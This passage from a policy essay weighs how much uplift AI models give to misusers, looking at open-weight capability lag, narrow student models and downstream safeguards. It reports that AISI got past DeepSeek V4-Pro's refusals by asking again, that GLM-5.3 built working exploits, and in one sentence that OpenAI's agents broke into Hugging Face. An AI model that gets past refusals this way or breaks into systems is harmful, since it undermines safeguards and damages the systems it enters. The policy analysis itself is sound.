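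A popular assistant could easily be worth more than that. However, the top of Righetti's range for expected deaths is more than 20 times the central estimate, and using it would raise the threshold to over 50 billion dollars. The calculation also leaves out cyberattacks, state programmes and every other kind of misuse.

### Misusers can turn to open-weight models

One objection to all four options is that a misuser can download a capable general model instead. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6–7 months as of 16 October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May.

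Other measurements are similar. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that open models lagged the frontier by 4–7 months on cyber, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber when it came out but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model first passing a score and an open model doing the same, and one of its gaps is around 10 months.

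These models have few working safeguards. AISI got only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, and got past them by asking again. The models can also do real damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

The simple model can account for other sources of help, because uplift is measured relative to them. Suppose a new open-weight model gives misusers 7 of the assistant's 10 points without a jailbreak. The assistant's own uplift falls to 3 points and its score to 0.6 per 1,000. The students' 0.2 points probably fall to zero, because the open model contains the same knowledge. Releasing the students instead of the assistant is still safer, but it now prevents 0.6 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts rather than 1.0, while users lose as much as before. Once open models fully match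 the assistant in a field, restricting the assistant prevents no attacks in that field.

The developer will keep improving its own model, so the assistant's uplift at any time is roughly what the best closed models have gained in the past few months. Those gains can be large, as in April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. Withholding a capability for half a year is useful if defenders use that time to prepare. The lag in cyber can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests.

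Some people dispute that open models help misusers more than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a risk-assessment group, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

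Open general models can make a specialist student more dangerous. A misuser can already use a good open model to plan the project and explain the results, and may lack only what the student provides, an accurate prediction of which viral shells will form. The student might therefore help a misuser more as open models improve at everything else.

### A model cannot judge intent

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of making models safe against misuse. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model never sees that page. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write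 ordinary emails too.

They make the same argument about biological weapons, where most of a terrorist's questions would be about general biology. So they want the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, to be downstream, where attackers use the output. They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also think developers can detect misuse more easily afterwards, from an account's whole history, than one request at a time.

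This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but it is weaker against narrow students. An invoice reader doesn't need information about why someone wants the date and the total, because it can't write emails. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will meet, while work on frontier models typically looks beyond any particular application. A student with one task and a known group of customers has a context of use, so the developer can assess it in the traditional way.

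The objection applies fully to dual-use student models such as the shell predictor. Besides vetting by the developer, they need someone else to control the next steps, for example by screening DNA orders.

Downstream defences also vary in quality. An email scanner can catch a phishing message before anyone reads it, and a failure usually costs one company some money. No comparable defence protects people from a released virus. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, sensibly argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it.

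Experts who have estimated the effect of safeguards expect a combination to work well. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept frontier models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures also brought the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, where AI let a tenth of non-experts make the virus.
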